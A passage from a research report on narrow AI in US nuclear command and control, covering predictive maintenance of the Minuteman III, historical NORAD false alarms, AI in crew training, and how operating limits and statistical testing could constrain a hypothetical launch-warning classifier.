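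Most of these are estimates of events that did not happen. When a technician replaces a part early, nobody finds out when it would have failed. If the technician takes the old part apart and finds a cracked bearing, that is decent evidence that the flag was right. A figure for avoided costs is weaker evidence because it also depends on the assumed cost of the failure. Army officials admitted that they could show examples of success but did not have the data to prove that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

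The Navy recorded 13 episodes of impaired performance among jet crews, from causes such as too little oxygen, in 2010 and 165 in 2017. It introduced a predictive tool for its F/A-18 jets in 2019 and reports a fall of about 80 per cent in these episodes. Counts of real episodes are better evidence than an imagined accident, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from that of anything else the Navy changed in those years.

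GAO cites an audit by the DOD Inspector General (2022), which found that the services did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts, twenty years after the Pentagon first told them to adopt the method. On the destroyer USS Mason, the crew did not act on the program's prompts during the first trial, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. After the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached its members, the crew acted on more of the prompts. The technicians' scepticism was useful in this case because they were partly right. Even a correct forecast may be of no use if no replacement part is available. Air Force officials had no extra spares to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker, and a shortage limited it on the B-1.

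GAO made 16 recommendations and, as of January 2026, listed nine as carried out and seven as still open. The Air Force, which maintains the land-based missiles and the bombers, has put one office in charge and written a plan for spreading predictive maintenance. It had promised measurable goals by December 2025 and a procedure for monitoring results by June 2026, but in January it had given GAO no update on either, so GAO could not yet confirm that it had a way to tell whether predictive maintenance works.

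### Minuteman III and the rest of the nuclear force

The Minuteman III is the American land-based intercontinental missile. The Air Force keeps 400 of them in silos across five states, controlled from 45 underground launch control centres. For decades the Air Force followed what Young, in *Programmed Depot Maintenance*, calls a "fly-to-fail" approach, which prioritised keeping missiles on alert over preventive work. In 2017 it began overhauling each silo and control centre every eight years.

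The new schedule came with a "predictive health measure", which scores the condition of each silo and control centre relative to the eight-year cycle. Missile wings use the scores to decide where to send limited staff and parts. Young, an officer in the organisation that created the measure, described it around 2017 as already informing these decisions, so it counts as "in service" at that date. The description could fit either a simple weighted checklist or machine learning, and Young gives no figures on whether low scores were followed by failures.

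Machine learning for Minuteman III maintenance is at an earlier stage. Virtualitics, a software company, announced a contract to use its prediction software for this purpose. It had already won funding to develop similar tools for the bomber fleet. BigDATAwire (2022) reported in November that the company's models would also take account of supply chains and technicians' schedules. These are a vendor's plans, without published results, so this use is best classed as "in development".

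The Air Force's more recent requests suggest that the data were not ready. McCrea's *Minuteman III program embraces digital sustainment tool* reports that the missile's programme office had hired another company to build a central hub to organise its data and display the fleet's health. Yet in July 2026 the Air Force asked industry for an "AI agent" to pull together about 60 disconnected systems, some on local hard drives. Earlier attempts at a central system had failed, according to the notice quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). Staff were still spending many hours on basic questions such as when a part might need replacing.

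According to GovDash's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)*, the notice is market research and commits no money, so this tool is only "proposed". It may not be narrow AI, because a program that answers questions about drawings, maintenance logs and parts lists sounds more like a general-purpose model with access to many files than a tool with one task. It would have no role in launching missiles, but a wrong answer about a part's condition could mislead the people who maintain the missiles.

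The evidence is less direct for other parts of the nuclear system. Rose, whose job at Space Systems Command covered military communications, suggested using historical data to plan maintenance and upgrades for the kind of equipment that satellites and ground stations depend on, to avoid unexpected interruptions. GAO's 2022 review did not cover the Space Force, so its findings do not extend to missile-warning ground stations. Navy guidance from the same year requires predictive maintenance on ships and submarines where practical, but allows exclusions for ballistic missile systems.

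Airborne command posts may be better suited to predictive maintenance. In *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts* (McDonald, 2026), an official says that Air Force predictive tools for engines are typically found where the service flies "a commercial style of engine". The E-4B, which can carry the president during a nuclear war, is a converted Boeing 747 with airliner-type engines. This makes it a natural candidate for such tools, though that is inferred from the engine type and doesn't show that the E-4B uses them.

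### Few units, rare failures, old parts and secret data

Airlines can learn from thousands of similar engines that fly every day, but the Air Force has only 45 Minuteman launch control centres. If a part fails once a year across all of them, ten years of records contain ten failures. If a model would have caught eight of those ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, because there are so few cases.

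Minor faults are more common. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that John Noonan, a former missile officer, told a panel that contact with an individual missile was lost "maybe three or four times" in his 300 alerts of 24 hours each. Across 400 missiles, that rate would give about 34 losses a year if he was counting all 50 missiles in the squadron, or about 170 if he was counting only the ten assigned to his control centre. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that a model could have a fair number of examples of losing contact with a single missile. It would have almost no examples of losing contact with a whole squadron, which matters far more and may have quite different causes.

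Past failure records become a less useful guide as equipment ages. The Air Force first deployed the Minuteman III in 1970 with a planned life of ten years, and because its replacement is late, it may have to keep the missile until 2050. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) reports that officials are confident this is possible but do not know how some ground electronics, including diodes, resistors and capacitors, will age. None of these parts has reached 80 years old, so no failure records exist for that age. A model could extend the trend from younger parts, but the trend might change at the ages of concern.

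Flight tests are a critical source of data on the Minuteman III's reliability, but each one uses up a missile. In 2020 the Air Force received permission to fly fewer of them to save parts, so it is getting less of this data as the missile ages. The Air Force is also looking for ways to keep the gyroscopes and accelerometers in the guidance system working until 2050, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force looks to keep Minuteman III guidance system running*.

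Older equipment may also lack the sensors that prediction needs. According to discussion at the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop, much of the US nuclear command system is not currently modern enough to support AI. Engineers can add sensors, but each one added to a nuclear system can itself break or let an attacker in.

Secrecy also divides the available data. The first phase of the proposed Minuteman tool would handle only controlled unclassified information, though later phases might add secret material. If the records of a fault are unclassified but its effect on the missile is secret, a model with access to only one set cannot learn the connection. Bureaucracy can also restrict access to data, as it does in other military work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examined AI for ammunition supply and air operations planning, and concluded that the main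 obstacle was access to data in local spreadsheets and slides, not the software.

### How prediction can widen a safety margin or use it up

Mishra and Reiner list "improving safety margins" as a separate use of narrow AI in NC3, but it is easier to understand as a possible result of monitoring and maintenance. A safety margin is how far a system operates from the point at which it fails or becomes unsafe.

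Suppose a radio needs at least 44 volts and a new power supply delivers 48. A typical supply loses 0.1 volts a month, and technicians replace every supply after 24 months, when a typical one has fallen to 45.6 volts, 1.6 above the minimum. But a bad supply that loses 0.2 volts a month reaches 44 after 20 months and fails before its replacement date. If a monitoring program instead prompts a replacement whenever a supply falls to 45.6 volts, technicians replace the bad one after 12 months and can leave a good one that loses only 0.05 volts a month in place for 48. Monitoring therefore keeps every supply at least 1.6 volts above the minimum, and technicians discard fewer good parts.

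Now a manager who is short of parts looks at the forecasts and decides that a margin of 1.6 volts is too large. Under a new rule, crews replace a supply only when its forecast reaches 44.4 volts. This leaves a margin of 0.4 volts and lets a typical supply run for 36 months instead of 24. If the forecast is 0.3 volts too high, and a bad supply loses another 0.2 volts while a snowstorm delays the crew for a month, the voltage drops to 43.9 and the radio fails. The new margin is safe only if the forecast is accurate, because it lacks the room the old one had for unforeseen errors.

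The risk is greater when the same model error affects every power supply. Under the old maintenance schedule, faulty supplies failed one at a time, and a backup could usually take over. If one model overestimates how long all the supplies will last and crews defer repairs on them, the main radio and its backup may deteriorate together.

Military officials told GAO that it was especially important not to set aside safety-critical preventive work, and that personnel must be sure of the analysis before they extend a maintenance interval. But longer intervals also produce much of the savings. The Navy attributed $100 million in avoided costs over five years to adjusting the intervals for H-1 gearboxes and other components. Minuteman III parts are scarce, so the pressure to defer maintenance will be strong.

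In *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) found that civil nuclear power plants used AI only for functions unrelated to safety. They expected the rules for any future use to depend on what the AI did, with extra requirements if it helped to set a plant's operating limits. By the same logic, a failure forecast for command and control equipment needs less proof if it only adds inspections to a fixed schedule than if it cancels them. Some of the workshop's participants overlooked this distinction when they ranked maintenance as a low-risk use. But McDonnell and colleagues put the maintenance of nuclear forces among the uses that could either raise or lower nuclear risk.

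### The faulty chip of June 1980

In 1980 NORAD sent a constant stream of test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 28 May a faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Staff recognised the display as an error and took no alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

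On 3 June the display showed two missiles and soon afterwards 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), officers realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different command posts saw different attacks. Even so, ending the conference that the warning had set off took 32 minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the chip's price as 46 cents.

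Predictive maintenance would probably not have helped. Digital chips often fail without a gradual decline, and engineers would be unlikely to estimate the lifespan of one cheap chip among thousands. NORAD spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these incidents before that June, so there was also no failure history to base predictions on.

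Anomaly detection looks more promising, since the fault had appeared for six seconds six days earlier. But people had already noticed it and were investigating, so a faster alert would have added little unless it also identified the faulty circuit. Anomaly detection on the messages themselves would have had a deeper problem, because a report of 200 missiles is extremely unusual in a stream that normally contains only zeros, whether or not the report is true. A program that blocked unusual messages would have stopped a real warning as well as the false one of 3 June.

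Comparing the outgoing message with the incoming data separates the two cases. NORAD could not see what it was sending, because its own display received the data by another route and stayed normal throughout. Afterwards it added a program to check that each outgoing message matched its input, and a screen that showed what the other command posts were receiving. It also removed the space for missile numbers from the test message. None of these fixes involves learning from data, and the last is hardly a software change. In 1981, GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* judged that the new format and error checks should prevent a repeat.

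Engineers first responded to the false alert of 3 June by changing the computer program so that it would recognise the error if it recurred. When it recurred on 6 June, the new check did not immediately identify it, and bomber crews started their engines again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from the defense secretary, Harold Brown, to President Jimmy Carter, reports that NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The check was designed for a known fault and still did not identify it immediately, which is a reason to doubt that a monitor will recognise faults it has not encountered before.

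### Fifty missiles out of contact in 2010

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. The squadron's five control centres regularly query each missile about its condition, but that morning the queries fell out of sync and blocked one another. The head of Global Strike Command explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* that crews restored normal monitoring once they had found the faulty control centre and shut it down.

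The Air Force said the public was never at risk (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*) and told the Associated Press (2010) that it never lost the ability to launch. But Noonan called the incident "a big deal" because one small circuit board had cut off so many missiles.

The case for prediction is stronger here than in 1980. Investigators suspected a circuit board, and the same type of part had already failed at two other missile sites, according to Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010). If one database had held all the failure records, an analyst might have noticed the pattern and sent out a work order to inspect every board of that type. Shared records would have been enough for this, without machine learning, and the Air Force was still trying to arrange them in 2026.

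However, an Air Force spokesman told the Associated Press that the cause could be the part itself or its installation. A model based on age would miss an installation error, because it would assign a badly fitted new board a lower risk than a well-fitted old one. These accounts all date from the first weeks after the failure, when the explanation was still provisional.

Monitoring could have helped more with the 45-minute outage. The crews could tell without an anomaly score that 50 missiles had gone silent, but they needed to know which control centre was causing the jam. If the five centres take turns to send queries, one written rule is enough to find a centre that transmits out of turn, and a program could apply it in seconds. The monitor would need its own connection to each centre, because the jam would also have blocked a report sent over the same network.

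## Training operators

Crews practise in simulators because faults like the one that cut off contact with 50 missiles in 2010 are too rare to learn from by experience. Mishra and Reiner list operator training among the jobs that narrow AI tools already do in NC3. American nuclear forces use many simulators, but no public source appears to identify an AI tool that trains the people who launch missiles, assess warnings or relay orders.

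### What crews practise now

Two officers run each Minuteman launch control centre. They must authenticate orders, launch or retarget missiles, and respond to faults and security alarms. New officers train first at Vandenberg in California, which has usually taken two to three months according to *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016), and then at their own base for another month or two. They learn the weapon system and war orders in a classroom, then rehearse in the Missile Procedures Trainer, a simulated control centre.

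Practice continues for as long as they serve. In December 2025, Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Training and Certification* (2025) raised the minimum simulator time from 12 to 16 hours a quarter. At least half must follow standard scripts that a support squadron writes with intelligence staff. Squadrons can write the other scripts around the weaknesses of a particular crew. (The change was due to lapse after a year unless the command made it permanent.)

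Some missile officers train to launch Minuteman missiles from the air, aboard an E-6 Mercury aircraft. ExecutiveGov reported that their squadron in Nebraska installed a virtual copy of the aircraft's battle staff compartment after a 2019 flood damaged its old trainer. The wider force practises together in Global Thunder, an annual nuclear command and control exercise. U.S. Strategic Command (2025) most recently announced the exercise in October 2025. The 2023 exercise took more than a year to plan.

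Much less is public about how warning officers train, but records of their work suggest that they need simulated attacks. Hart and Goldwater's Senate report shows that from January 1979 to June 1980, command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and 147 about possible threats to North America. None involved an actual attack, so the officers had plenty of practice at dismissing harmless events but could practise recognising a real attack only in simulations. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether controllers' training struck the right balance between following checklists and using judgement, but did not answer the question.

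### Writing scenarios and playing the enemy

AI could take on four training tasks:

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What the instructor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing scenarios | Training goals, equipment data, old scripts | A timeline of events and messages | Checks and edits the script |
| Playing the enemy | The state of the simulation, the enemy's aims, permitted moves | The enemy's next move | Sets the aims and can stop or overrule the program |
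| Adjusting difficulty | The trainee's results so far | The level of the next exercise | Sets limits and decides when the trainee moves on |
| Scoring | Logs of switches, messages and timings | A list of missed or late steps | Judges why each error happened and how much it matters |

Suppose an instructor wants a crew to practise handling an order during a radio fault. The program might cut the satellite link at minute 3, deliver a valid order by land line at minute 7 and send a corrupted copy at minute 8. It can produce fifty versions, so crews cannot memorise the answer. But it may also make mistakes, such as delivering an order over the link it has just cut. A written rule can catch that contradiction, but if a scenario rewards an action that real procedures forbid, probably only an instructor will notice.

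The main benefit of using AI in training exercises would be saving staff time. The US Army's Special Warfare Center and School argues that many exercises lack people and hours rather than imagination. In NATO's exercise Loyal Leda 2026, a small team gave an AI agent the reference documents and used it to help generate events during the unscripted phase. NATO Allied Command Transformation plans to use such a system for the 2027 exercise. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a language model that played a superior headquarters in an exercise at the US Army's staff college. These uses are "in development" outside nuclear command. The staff college used a general-purpose model and NATO probably did too, so neither case is evidence about narrow AI.

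A launch crew encounters the enemy mostly through jammed radios, cut cables and suspicious messages. A program simulating that enemy could learn from earlier sessions that a crew always tries the satellite link first, and jam it. Global Strike Command already has a simulator with automated opposing forces, but it is for aircrews, and those forces may only follow written rules. According to an article on the website of Kratos, a defence company, the simulator trained 59 new aircrew members in a year.

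The Air Force has larger plans for wargames, in which AI agents would represent "every entity" on both sides. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, told an audience in November 2026 that it did not really know how to include the fog of war. Niewood thought simulated commanders might help, according to Losey's *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (2026).

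### Adjusting difficulty and scoring crews

A simple adaptive program makes the next exercise harder after two successes in a row and easier after any failure. If *p* is the trainee's chance of success, the difficulty settles where a step up is as likely as a step down:

p² = 1/2, so p ≈ 0.71

The trainee then succeeds about seven times in ten, whatever their skill, so practice stays demanding without becoming hopeless. This suits fault-finding, but not steps that crews must almost never get wrong, such as authenticating an order. Even 20 correct authentications in a row would show only that the trainee's error rate is below about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

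Instructors already adapt training by hand. After a 2014 cheating scandal in the missile force, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that instructors were tailoring training to each officer's experience. An adaptive program would do this more often and use more detailed records.

Scoring software works best when a task has one right answer. It can easily detect from a log that a crew skipped an authentication step, but judgement is harder to score. Suppose three of four simulated sensors show nothing, and a warning officer reports low confidence that an attack is under way. If the script says that the attack is real, a program that scores against the script will mark a sensible reading of the evidence as wrong. Trainees would then learn to guess what the scriptwriter intended. An instructor should instead compare the answer with the evidence the officer had at the time.

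Scores can also spoil practice if they affect careers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that investigators of the cheating at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana found that "the separation between training and evaluation" had been "lost". Under the 2025 rules, classroom tests should be open-book, and units record the results without attributing them to individuals. Software that logged every mistake in the simulator could bring back the pressure over scores unless units restricted access to the logs.

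### Programmes in the nuclear force

New training projects for American nuclear forces are digital, but their public descriptions don't mention AI for crew procedures. Pham (2026) reports in *Sentinel AETC FTU Groundbreaking Ceremony at Vandenberg SFB* that construction began in August on a training centre for Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III. The centre should open in the early 2030s.

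Global Strike Command uses MindGym at all eight of its bases. Users do exercises in a small reflective room while a headband measures their brain activity (Thurman, 2026, *Global Strike Reimagines Readiness With Tactical Training Simulator*). MindGym trains concentration and reaction time, not launch procedures. The Air Force is also expanding EARL, an AI-enhanced virtual reality system that it hopes will save fuel (Fletcher, 2026, *Air Force expands training with EARL, an AI-enhanced simulator*), but EARL is not known to train nuclear command crews.

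Air University's *AI & Nuclear Command and Control or Other Areas* lists a research question from the missile wing at Malmstrom about where AI could support the nuclear enterprise, if not in command and control. Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop thought AI might suit training and wargames, though nobody had explored the risks well. The table therefore marks all four tasks for missile crews, warning officers and communications staff as "proposed".

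No nuclear force appears to have published a controlled trial of adaptive training either. A fair trial would assign crew members at random to adaptive or ordinary training, and test both groups months later on unfamiliar scenarios. Suppose 80 per cent pass after ordinary training and 90 per cent after adaptive training. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, each group would need:

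(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 196 people

The 45 Minuteman control centres have only 90 officers on duty at a time, so a trial would occupy much of the force. Trials with pilots would be easier to run, but the results would apply only roughly to missile officers, because pilots get constant feedback from the aircraft, while a missile officer may go months without seeing a serious fault.

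### Patterns that real crises may not follow

Simulators have to show attacks far more often than they happen, so trainees can learn to overestimate the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose half of all training scenarios are attacks and half are false alarms, and a certain pattern on the display appears in 90 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of false alarms. In the simulator, the pattern means an attack nine times in ten. On duty, if one alarm in 1,000 is real, as in the earlier example of launch detection, the same pattern means an attack less than once in 100 times. Instructors can include more false alarms and teach the real odds separately, but they can't match the real rate of attacks because trainees would then almost never see one.

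A scenario generator that learns from old scripts may vary the details but keep their assumptions, such as an attack that always appears first on satellites and then on radar. A simulated enemy also depends on assumptions. Developers would have to guess much of China's behaviour, for example, because China has not recently fought a major regional war that Americans could observe, as the retired general David Deptula pointed out at Niewood's talk.

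Expectations about what an attack looks like can also help operators. In June 1980, officers dismissed the false missile counts partly because they made no sense as an attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. A program could usefully generate that scenario, since scriptwriters may tend to write more orderly attacks.

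### Keeping the skills that a tool replaces

A warning officer who relies on a good sensor fusion tool may gradually forget how to compare separate satellite and radar reports. If the tool fails once in 1,000 cases and the officer practises 50 cases a year with it, the officer will see a failure about once every 20 years.

McDonnell and colleagues list loss of skill and unskilled use of AI among the ways AI could increase nuclear risk. Participants in the 2025 workshop also heard that operators who relied too much on AI might panic if it failed. These are plausible expert judgements, but nobody appears to have measured loss of skill in nuclear crews.

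Instructors can make the tool fail more often in the simulator, but crews that see a failure in every session may stop trusting a good tool. It is probably better to switch the tool off for some sessions, say four of a missile crew's 16 hours a quarter, and to score those sessions separately, because good scores with the tool can hide poor ones without it. The same applies to headquarters staff. US Indo-Pacific Command used online AI tools in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise for the first time in 2025 (Defense One, 2025), and staff who rehearse only with such tools will not find out how well they can work without them.

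### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

In 1979 NORAD was still developing the computers in Cheyenne Mountain, its underground command post in Colorado, but it already relied on them for live warning and tested new software on the same system. On 9 November, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack reached the live warning display, and the computers automatically sent it to other command centres. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines.

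Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real, so they correctly began their alert procedures. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included the president.

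Unlike the random numbers of June 1980, the test scenario simulated a coherent attack. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, without NORAD's processing, and within a minute officers there noticed that this data contradicted the apparent attack. The warning satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches.

Brown wrote that officials judged the attack false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, and the transmission of the test data lasted three minutes. The two accounts may use different start or end points.

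By then, ten fighters and the airborne command post meant for the president had taken off, though neither the president nor Brown was aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nuclear forces had not raised their alert level.

The National Security Archive also connects the incident with a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide. An assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The date is doubtful because accounts usually place the November alarm in mid-morning, Washington time, whereas the alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m.

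The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. Washington replied that the complaint was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought the reply insulting and was disturbed by officials' complacency about false alerts.

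### Separating tests from live warning

Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, but investigators never established this. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that they could not reproduce the exact failure and that the cause might be human error, computer error or both.

Brown had already told Carter that a repeat was impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. He was too confident, since a rule for people may not prevent a fault in the computer. In a memorandum apparently from March 1980, the Department of Defense described two further errors and sent an official to NORAD to recommend more corrections.

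NORAD's stronger fix was a second set of computers, housed in a test centre in Colorado Springs, that did the same work as the Cheyenne Mountain system but had no physical or electrical connection to it. The centre began operating in September 1980 and cost $16 million. Engineers could overload the software there with simulated missiles without risk of sending them to a live display. GAO concluded in 1981 that this type of false alert should not recur. The centre opened too late for the alarm of 6 June 1980, which occurred while NORAD was running its live system to reproduce the fault of three days earlier.

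Global Strike Command similarly tells missile units to train away from working control centres as much as possible. If they train in one, the commander on duty stays in charge and real events take priority over simulated ones. If a trainee misses a real change that needs an immediate response, the instructor must point it out at once.

Some exercises have to use the real equipment, because a simulator can test whether the crew knows what to do but not whether the missile would respond. About twice a year, the Air Force simulates Minuteman launches in the field to check that the deployed system works. *Minot Simulates ICBM Launches*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an exercise with six simulated launches.

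## How limits on a tool's task, data and authority work

Keeping simulated attacks off live displays limits where a program gets its data and where it sends its results. Mishra and Reiner make the much broader claim that the narrow AI tools in NC3 "operate within tightly defined parameters and rules of engagement". They give no footnote for this claim and do not set out the parameters or rules in their primer.

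Rules of engagement are orders that specify when military forces may use force, against whom and how much. A fighter pilot's rules might permit firing only at an aircraft that has fired first or that a commander has declared hostile. The term doesn't fit a translation program or a tool that predicts when a power supply will fail, because neither uses force. The primer includes no such rules for any tool on its list. Classified ones may exist, but Mishra and Reiner probably use the term more loosely to mean restrictions on what each tool may do.

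"Parameters" is vague too. In machine learning, the word usually means the fitted numbers inside a model, not restrictions on its use. The primer's glossary also describes AI agents, which plan and act with some independence, as operating "within defined parameters", so the phrase doesn't distinguish a narrow tool from a far more open-ended one.

One can make the claim checkable by splitting it into six operating limits: one task, approved inputs, permitted outputs, no power to act, separation from other networks, and controlled updates.

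### Six limits on one launch classifier

Take an invented classifier that sorts tracks from infrared warning satellites. Its specification might look like this:

| Limit | Setting for the classifier |
|---|---|
| One task | Label each track "launch", "not a launch" or "uncertain" |
| Approved inputs | Track records from four named satellites, less than ten seconds old |
| Permitted outputs | The track's number, one of the three labels and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 |
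| No power to act | No ability to delete a track, send a warning or point a sensor |
| Separation | Its own computer, with one link in and one link out |
| Controlled updates | One approved version, which changes only after a full retest and two signatures |

The classifier's structure enforces much of the limit on its task, since a program that can produce only three labels cannot draft a war plan. But people can still misuse its output. Staff may start to read a score of 90 as a 90 per cent chance of attack, although the developers tested the score only for sorting tracks, and even a real launch may be carrying a weather satellite. A written statement of purpose and a list of the displays and programs allowed to receive the score help prevent such untested uses. Auditors can compare the actual recipients with the list and ask users what they think the score means.

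A small program, here called a gate, enforces the limit on inputs by checking each record before it reaches the classifier. It checks the record's digital signature, a code that shows which device sent the record and whether anyone has changed it since. It also checks the record's age and format, and whether its values are within an allowed range. Testers can send thousands of bad records, some unsigned, some old and some with missing fields, and count how many get through. If test scenarios had carried a different signature from live data, a gate like this could have kept the simulated attack of November 1979 out of the live warning system. A gate can also be too strict. If it accepts only the brightness values of past launches, it will reject the record of a missile with a dimmer engine, so rejected records should still reach the crew, marked as unassessed.

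A second gate checks the classifier's outputs. Three labels and 101 possible scores make 303 valid combinations, so testers can try every one and confirm that the gate blocks a wide range of other outputs. The gate keeps a garbled result from setting off something unexpected in the next program. After the false alerts of June 1980, NORAD applied a similar limit by removing the space for missile numbers from its test messages. However, the gate checks only the form of an output, so it would pass "Launch, 97" even if nothing had launched.

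Administrators deny the classifier any power to act by giving its account no permission to delete tracks or send messages. Leaving out any physical connection to a transmitter is safer still. These limits stop a wrong label from becoming an action before a person has looked at it. Testers can check them by logging in as the classifier and attempting each forbidden action, which should fail every time and leave an entry in the log. Most American nuclear weapons have a much stronger limit of this kind, the permissive action link. Hays describes these links as electronic locks that allow arming only on an authenticated and authorised command, so a classifier's label would not be enough.

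The classifier can still have more authority in practice than its permissions grant. If the crew's display hides every track labelled "not a launch", the label has the same effect as deleting the track. Testers therefore have to examine the programs that receive the classifier's output as well as its permissions.

Engineers can enforce separation with a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Separation makes it much harder for an intruder or a fault to spread from the classifier to other systems, though the link can still carry false tracks. Testers try to send data backwards and look for forgotten connections, such as a technician's laptop. They should also switch the classifier off and check that the crew can still do the job. If the classifier had been removing 80 per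 cent of false tracks and the unit had then cut its staff, the crew might be overwhelmed without it, even if all the systems were connected correctly.

To control updates, the computer can calculate the program's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and start the program only if that fingerprint is on an approved list. Testers check this by changing one character and confirming that the program doesn't start. Before approving a new version, they run it and the old one on the same archive and examine every track that the two label differently. These checks keep out untested changes, whether from an attacker or a well-meaning engineer.

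Controlled updates also rule out learning while the tool is in use. SIPRI notes that some models continue to adjust their parameters after deployment, and Mishra and Reiner describe narrow AI as able to learn from its environment and improve. Such learning is compatible with tight limits only if it happens offline and somebody approves the result. This delays updates, so when a rival fields a new missile, the approved version may keep mislabelling it until the retest is finished.

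### The case for trusting a limited tool

With all six limits in place, the same version of the classifier gives the same label to the same track, so engineers can replay any mistake and find its cause. Testers can check the gates, permissions and links without a recording of a nuclear attack. If the classifier gets a label wrong, the only harm should be a misleading entry on a screen that also shows the raw track and other sensors' readings. The logs show which version produced the label, which record it used, and who approved that version.

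Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists six conditions that make a use of AI in this field less risky: mistakes do little harm, companies already pursue something similar, people have time to review the output, they can compare it with a clear ground truth, the rest of the system can run without the AI, and people can prevent the worst consequences of a failure. Lin does not combine the conditions into one score, because they measure different things, but thinks a use makes more sense the more of them it meets.

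Applied to the launch classifier and to a tool that predicts power supply failures, the conditions give quite different results:

| Lin's condition | Power supply predictor | Launch classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Usually | No |
| Commercial equivalent | Yes, such as airline maintenance | Only loosely, such as wildfire detection |
| Time for review | Days or weeks | Minutes at most |
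| Clear ground truth | Yes, if technicians inspect the part | For past launches, but not for a nuclear attack |
| System works without it | Yes | Yes, if crews keep the raw tracks and their skills |
| Protection against the worst outcome | A backup power supply | A second sensor and human review |

The operating limits mainly help with the last two rows. The first four depend on the job itself, and a gate or data diode can't give a warning crew more time or supply recordings of a nuclear war. The same limits can therefore make the maintenance tool fairly safe but leave the launch classifier with serious risks.

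Clear responsibility may be the least certain of the advantages. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as AI systems become more autonomous, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes less clear who is answerable for the outcome. They are writing about systems more autonomous than a track classifier, but a milder version of the problem could arise if six offices are each responsible for one limit and each can show that its own part worked. NORAD never established whether a person or a computer had caused the false alarm of November 1979.

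### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

The limits restrict what happens after a wrong label. Finding out how often the labels are wrong takes a different kind of test.

Suppose the military requires the classifier to fail less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.9999ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

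0.9999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 failure-free trials are therefore enough. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. Testers must choose the plan in advance, because extending a test after each failure until it passes would weaken the result.

A computer can run 30,000 tracks quickly, but it is hard to find 30,000 that resemble real use and are independent of one another. A deterministic classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so replaying one recording 30,000 times counts as one trial. Making 100 slight variations of each of 300 recordings may not be much better. If all the variations of a recording pass or fail together, the test amounts to 300 trials and can show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

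The test result applies only to the mix of conditions tested. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 test tracks come from days when low sunlight reflects off high clouds, as it did in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. If the classifier fails on none of those 300, its failure rate in such conditions could still be as high as about 1 in 100. If half the live tracks in one autumn week come from such conditions, the classifier could fail as often as once in 200 uses that week, which is 50 times the permitted rate.

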